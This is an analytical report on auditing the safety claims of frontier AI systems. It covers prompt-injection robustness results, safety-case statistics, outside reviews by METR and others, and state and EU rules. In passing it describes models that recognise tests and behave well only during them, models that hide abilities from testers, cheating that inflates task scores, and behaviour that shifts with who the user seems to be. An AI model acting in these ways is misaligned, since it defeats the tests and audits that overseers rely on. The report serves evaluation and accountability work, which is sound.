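OpenAI's September report describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol". The evidence comes from internal tests and an outside test by Gray Swan.

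| Evidence | What OpenAI reports | What an auditor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed beforehand | The earlier model is the comparison | The smallest improvement that would count |
| Exact counts | 1,810 attacks in the outside test | The number of scenarios they cover, and the number of internal attacks |
| Suitable interval | Rates alone | An interval for the difference |
| Positive control | The outside attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing more for this comparison |
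| Tested elicitation | Up to 15 attempts, across coding, tool use and computer use | Attackers who adapt to Astra |
| Checked grader | No error rates beside the results | Error rates on each model |
| Result that would have reversed the conclusion | None stated beside the results | A statement of one |

In the internal tests of instructions hidden in outside material, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. If 0.21% is simply the number of failures divided by the number of attacks, Astra must have faced at least 466 attacks. Chance is then very unlikely to explain the improvement, unless many of the attacks were nearly identical.

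The outside test found a smaller improvement. Gray Swan estimated that the probability of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would have fallen about 3.5-fold, from 2.1% to 0.6%.

Training may explain part of the difference. OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train Astra and to produce the internal tests, so the model may have learned to recognise that attacker's style. The outside result is therefore the better guide to how Astra would handle unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI took more care with its fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals), half of which came from an attacker it had kept out of training.

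Sampling error is also unlikely to explain the outside result. Even if all attacks within a scenario succeeded or failed together, the 95% interval for the improvement would exclude zero if the test had at least 31 independent scenarios. The test included 1,810 attacks, so it probably had more scenarios than that.

Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. If GPT-5.6 Sol didn't have equivalent safeguards, some of Astra's improvement over it comes from the safeguards rather than the model. The attacks also came from competitions held no later than April 2026, months before Astra's release, so the attackers had probably not adapted to it. VentureBeat warns against comparing a score of 0.963 on known attacks with a 31.5% success rate for an attacker that adapted to an Anthropic browser agent, because the two figures measure different things.

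The evidence supports the claim that, on attacks Gray Swan collected in early 2026, Astra with its safeguards was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out a hostile instruction within 15 attempts. It doesn't show that Astra is safe enough to handle untrusted material unsupervised, because OpenAI doesn't give a tolerable rate to compare with 8.5%. The finding applies only to Astra, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers its successors.

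Some claims about hostile instructions come with much less evidence to audit. According to VentureBeat, Google's launch materials for Gemini 3 claimed stronger resistance to prompt injection but gave no number. An auditor with only those materials would mark the claim "not shown".

### How a safety case combines evidence

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, usually based on several kinds of evidence. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) says that safety cases often rely on two premises: that a model which doesn't show an ability in testing probably can't cause harm with it, and that testers will see weaker versions of an ability before the dangerous one appears. Both premises depend on good elicitation, so a single weakness in elicitation could undermine both.

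If sources of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose an acceptable model always passes each of three tests, and an unacceptable one passes each 20% of the time. One pass favours the model being acceptable by 5 to 1, and three independent passes by 125 to 1.

Now suppose that 10% of unacceptable models recognise all three tests and behave well in them, while the rest pass each test about 11% of the time. The pass rate on any single test is still 20%, so each test looks as informative as before. But an unacceptable model now passes all three about 10% of the time, and three passes favour the acceptable model by only 9.9 to 1. The ratio can't exceed 10 to 1, however many such tests the company adds.

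In general, the limit is 1 divided by the chance that an unacceptable model passes everything because of the shared flaw. To reach 100 to 1 in this example, the company would need another source of evidence, worth about 10 to 1, that test recognition can't affect. Kaur makes the same argument in terms of information, saying that if one strategy governs a model's behaviour in every test, it limits how much can be learned from all the tests together. Using one faulty grader throughout or overlooking the same path to harm in every test can have the same effect.

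Layers of safeguards can share weaknesses too. On OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, which leaves 85 of every 1,000 for the other layers to catch. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of all 1,000 requests but only 60% of those 85, because requests that get past the refusals are also harder for it to spot. Then 34 get through both layers, compared with about four if the classifier also caught 95% of the 85. An auditor should therefore ask how well the classifier does on the requests that the model failed to refuse.

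Kaur suggests calculating the most confidence that each source of evidence could contribute and rejecting any safety case that claims more than its sources could jointly provide. This check would be useful for tests with known error rates, but it is much harder to apply to expert judgement or studies of a model's internal activity. Kaur is not confident that it would work for real safety cases.

### What carries over from drug trials

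Kaur writes that early drug regulators accepted small trials with no observed harm as evidence of safety. After failures such as thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, medicine came to require trials that are large enough for their purpose and registered in advance. AI companies could adopt both requirements with few changes, and limit their claims to what their tests are large enough to show.

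Medical researchers may use blood pressure as a quick substitute for strokes, but only if it predicts strokes in the patients who will take the drug. A refusal rate is a similar substitute for harm in real use. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. Requests within the sets were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real queries. The real queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how well the sets represent attackers. But a company that wants to generalise from a refusal test needs evidence linking the test's results to failures in real use.

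Other parts of the comparison with drug trials are weaker. Unlike a drug, a model may behave differently because it is being tested, and some users search for ways to make it fail, which patients rarely do. Models also change quickly, while a drug's formula stays the same. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only 75 days after GPT-6 Astra.

Drug side effects mostly fall on patients, who can weigh them against the benefits, but a dangerous model can harm people who never used it. Regulators can also leave very rare side effects to monitoring after approval, because doctors can stop prescribing a drug after the first cases. Relying on monitoring after release is a poor plan for a model if the first case could be a catastrophe.

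AI testers can run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point, whereas medical researchers can't reset a patient and try again. AI testers can also give two models exactly the same task and read everything that happened. AI companies therefore have less excuse for small automated tests, though this doesn't apply to trials with people.

### Proposals for reproducible safety claims

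An outsider who can repeat a test can find many of the errors described in earlier sections. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), addressed to a leading machine learning conference, argues that the claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. A conclusion that a model poses no serious risk may come with only a summary, whereas ordinary research papers often come with code and data.

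They propose that authors list every safety claim in a paper along with its scope, meaning the model version, test environment, active safeguards and known uncertainties. Each claim would then fall into one of three tiers:

| Access to the evidence | What the claim could support |
|---|---|
| Public | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Confidential, for independent reviewers | Strong but qualified conclusions |
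| None, even in confidence | Background only, not a verdict that a model is below a threshold or safe to release |

The last row is the most useful for an auditor. Under it, a company can keep evidence secret but can't then use that evidence to justify a release. Without confidential review, many of the private interviews and redacted measurements behind recent verdicts on AI research would be weak evidence.

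Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that strict rules wouldn't drive companies away from the conference, because companies want the credibility of peer review and already show some private evidence to outsiders. That may be true of companies that want to publish scientific papers, but companies can release a safety report without a conference's approval. The pilot would also handle at most five confidential papers per cycle, so it could cover only a small share of the industry's claims.

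Reproducing a result shows only that someone else can get the same number. A test with a faulty grader or an irrelevant proxy will give the same wrong answer each time. An auditor should therefore vary the setup as well as repeat the original test.

### Rare catastrophes, delay and paperwork

Some critics argue that no amount of sampling can certify that a catastrophe is rare enough. Kaur's calculations support them for ordinary tests with fixed prompts. If a company can run at most 100,000 independent trials, a test with no failures can't favour one failure rate over another twice as high by 2 to 1 when the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For a ratio of 100 to 1, the higher rate must be at least about 9 in 100,000. Rescoring the same responses can't add information that the test didn't collect.

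Expert campaigns can provide stronger evidence. In Kaur's example, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. At those rates, three independent campaigns would be 729 times as likely to all fail on an acceptable model as on an unsafe one. But the company would have to establish those rates. To show with 95% confidence that a campaign breaks at least 90% of unsafe models, the company would need it to break 29 out of 29 positive controls, and the controls would have to resemble the real danger.

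Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can't set an upper limit on a model's ability, because better elicitation might always reveal more. For misuse, they accept that testers may only need to elicit more than likely attackers could. Helpful-only versions of the model and extra training can give testers that advantage, but testers lose it if attackers steal the model's weights. A claim that rules out misuse on these grounds therefore needs evidence about security as well as test scores.

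The objection is harder to answer for a model that might act against its developers. Such a model could hide abilities from testers or use ones they never found. Barnett and Thiergart note that tempting a model to misbehave can reveal misalignment but can't robustly show that the model is aligned. When neither sampling nor other evidence can meet the required standard, the finding should be "not shown", even if no feasible test would have changed it. A company may still decide to accept the risk, but it shouldn't describe that decision as a test result.

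A second objection is that strict standards favour delay. Delay does harm, especially if users switch to a less careful competitor, and the cost-of-error rule accounts for this by lowering L. But much of the missing evidence would take little time to provide. Kaur examined nine public reports and found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both failures and trials. Companies already have those counts. Positive controls and new expert campaigns take longer, so a company should prepare them before the final model is ready and reuse them for later models.

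Finally, a checklist can reward companies for filling in forms. Kaur's reporting template has 22 fields for each category of harm, so a company with 16 categories would have 352 entries. Some repeat others, so an auditor should start with the entries that could change the finding. For a null result, these are usually the number of independent trials and the share of positive controls that the test detected. The auditor should then regrade a random sample of the transcripts, because an exact failure count on a form can still be wrong.

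## What outside auditors can check and what laws require

Anyone can recalculate a confidence interval from published counts. An auditor needs the company's transcripts to regrade them, and its internal records to find runs that the company left out of its report.

### What each kind of access can reveal

| Access | Errors it can reveal | Errors it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Published report | Intervals that are too narrow, verdicts that don't follow from the scores, missing details | Wrong counts, faulty grading, unreported runs |
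| Public version of the model | Scores that nobody else can reproduce, or that change with the prompt | Abilities that safeguards hide, faults in unreleased snapshots |
| Model before release, with safeguards off | Weak elicitation, refusals or cheating that distort scores | Results the company left out, faults that take longer to find than the schedule allows |
| Internal records and staff | Unreported runs, miscounted answers, gaps in safeguards | Anything the company didn't record or doesn't show the auditor |

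If an auditor reruns a test through public access and gets a different score, that doesn't prove the published score was wrong, because the company may also have changed the model since its own test.

Testing before release can show how much a score depends on the scoring rule. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June with access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning. METR estimates how long people would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR doesn't consider its test reliable at the higher figure. A reader who saw only one of these estimates wouldn't know that the scoring rule could change it more than 20-fold.

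An auditor with access to internal records can look for missing runs by sampling. Suppose a company left 5% of its runs out of the published totals. An auditor who picks 59 runs at random from the logs and checks whether the company counted each one has a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. This works only if the logs are complete, so the auditor should also compare them with records of computing use.

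Auditors with internal access can also find weak safeguards. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research ran a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities.

Auditors can still miss problems outside their assignment. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, but not the sections on chemical and biological weapons. The report had not considered the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models as a source of risk, and the eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers was on those platforms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

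### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. It defines an audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's systems, practices, and safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information. The scale's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust.

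| Level | What the auditor does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and mainly assesses a particular system | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and assesses risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
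| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted, and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The audit's level limits how strong its conclusions can be. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the company has given the auditor seriously misleading data. Analysing the same data more carefully won't reduce that chance, however impressive the test results are. To reduce it, the auditor would need information that the company doesn't control, or a way to verify what the company supplies.

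Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria instead of only checking the company's. Several of them work for METR or Apollo Research, which test models and could gain from more demand for audits. That is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, but the scale is useful whoever does the auditing.

### What evaluators disclose about their own work

Readers can't judge an outside assessment without knowing its terms, such as what access the evaluators had and how they were chosen and paid. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside groups. Each report was scored on nine features, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.15 for the method, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how the company chose and paid the evaluators.

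Seven of the 20 reports gave some information about access, but none gave a comprehensive account. Only three, all from developers, mentioned how the evaluators were selected or paid, and none of the seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute did. Twelve described the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background, such as their track record.

The scores measure disclosure, so a well-run evaluation could score badly if few of its details were published. The survey also predates METR's 2026 reviews, which usually state what the company provided and what control the company had over the text.

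### METR's review of Anthropic's February report

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is the clearest example of what deeper access adds. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

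The review began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a private supplement with the survey questions and some results of its internal monitoring. The team could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a full draft on 14 April, and published the review on 8 May.

The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50% chance", so even if all 16 had chosen it, each might have thought the chance was 40%. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people give any percentage.

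Five of the 16 participants (31%, exact 95% interval 11% to 59%) did not choose the lowest option at first. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But METR learned, only through its correspondence with the company, that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An outside reader could not have found this mistake, although they could have criticised the small sample.

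METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. METR based its agreement on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. With only Anthropic's original evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. In the previous section's terms, its finding on the original report would be "not shown".

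METR wrote a second version of its review to reflect corrections it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic's next staff survey, on Claude Mythos Preview, left out the follow-up conversations that METR had criticised, although the criticism may not have been the reason.

### Who controls the text

METR's agreements with companies have varied a lot over the past year. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August Risk Report. METR's study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was much more extensive, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny.

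| METR's assessment | Material | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February report (May) | Private supplement and answers to questions | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | Model versions, raw reasoning and a questionnaire | OpenAI had to review and approve the text |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August report (October) | Internal report only | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
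| Acceleration of research at Anthropic (November) | Internal data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information; redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Redactions made the assessment with the deepest access the hardest for the public to check. Anthropic said they were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it used that right to publish a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers where they still have to trust METR's interpretation.

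Companies could leave the pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* at any point before approving the use of their private information, without METR disclosing that they had left. If companies with worse findings were more likely to leave, the published results would make the industry look safer than it was. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

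### Independence, skills and secrecy

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports six people received company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices.

Critics doubt that such a team can be independent. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of METR's staff from assessing Anthropic.

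METR can reply that it doesn't depend on Anthropic for money. It took no payment for the autumn assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and it raised about $71 million in commitments from February to August. METR's public disagreements with Anthropic don't rule out the influence of friendships, since it accepted the company's conclusion about the level of risk in both of its reviews of automated research. A second team without such ties could assess the same evidence, and any difference between the two verdicts would indicate how much the choice of auditor matters.

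When the company pays its auditor, the conflict of interest is more direct. Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors.

Working inside the company creates another conflict. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo warns that auditors who join staff for Friday drinks will find it harder to criticise them, but he also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents. Rotating auditors between companies would let them interview staff with less time to become friends, although each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

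A model may also behave differently with an auditor inside the company than with ordinary customers. The research group Transluce found that models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed the user worked for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an auditor who uses internal tools should still repeat some tests through an ordinary customer account.

Chiodo also argues that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team. For example, when METR reviewed the February report, it did not closely investigate Anthropic's treatment of AI research as an early warning for the automation of other dangerous fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organisations work together or hire specialists. Anthropic is already working with SecureBio and the consulting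 firm Accenture as well as METR.

Companies have legitimate concerns that attackers could steal sensitive information from auditors. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a system that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes no sensitive information was obtained in either case. Companies can reduce this risk by letting auditors read the most sensitive records on company premises, which is better than withholding them.

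Audits can also go out of date quickly. METR published its review nine weeks after receiving the private material, and by then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding come with a list of the conditions under which it holds, and expire when they change. An auditor could do a yearly review of practices that change slowly, such as how a company logs its runs, and test each new model separately.

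### Whether companies act on outside findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and other outside groups. Of the findings, 179 met its criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly attributed to the finding.

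This is weaker evidence of inaction than it sounds, because a company that fixed a fault without crediting the outside group would count as not responding. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 faults, the share without an adequate response would be 43%, not 86%. An outsider can't tell which figure is closer to the truth, but companies could settle this by publishing what they did about each finding.

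Governments did not often act either. The researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

### What the laws require

Most of the rules so far require companies to publish information, and few set a standard for the evidence behind it.

| Rule | What it requires companies to publish | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments for new frontier models | Incident reports; no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
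| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | A safety framework | Incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | A framework similar to California's | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries, where needed | Rigorous evaluations, and reasons why the remaining risk is acceptable |

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies can verify their claims. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain this approach and argue that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. The law requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require them to give sample sizes or confidence intervals.

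The closest SB 53 comes to a standard of proof is its ban on misleading statements, which exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. So a company that honestly reports "no significant decline" after a tiny test would probably comply. The law allows companies to redact trade secrets and security details, but they must keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could check it later.

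New York's law will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California generally allows 15 days. Such reports can reveal failures that tests missed, but only after those failures have happened.

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). If auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, a company with lenient cut-offs could pass every year. If OpenAI kept releasing models 75 days apart, each annual audit would have to cover about five of them.

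The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring companies to prove their statistical claims. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code calls for evaluations that are reproducible, measure what they are meant to measure, and give results that hold outside the test. Its examples of good practice include large enough samples and checks of statistical power. It also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a company can't find qualified ones.

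Companies that sign must explain to the EU's AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that explanation. They must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like but not to verify its grading. If a grader misgraded 20% of the outputs, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of five random outputs was misgraded.

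In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance. Its January 2026 draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, covers how to choose tests, run them and report the results. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST published in February, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. Auditors in Illinois could use this guidance to judge whether a company's tests support its claims.
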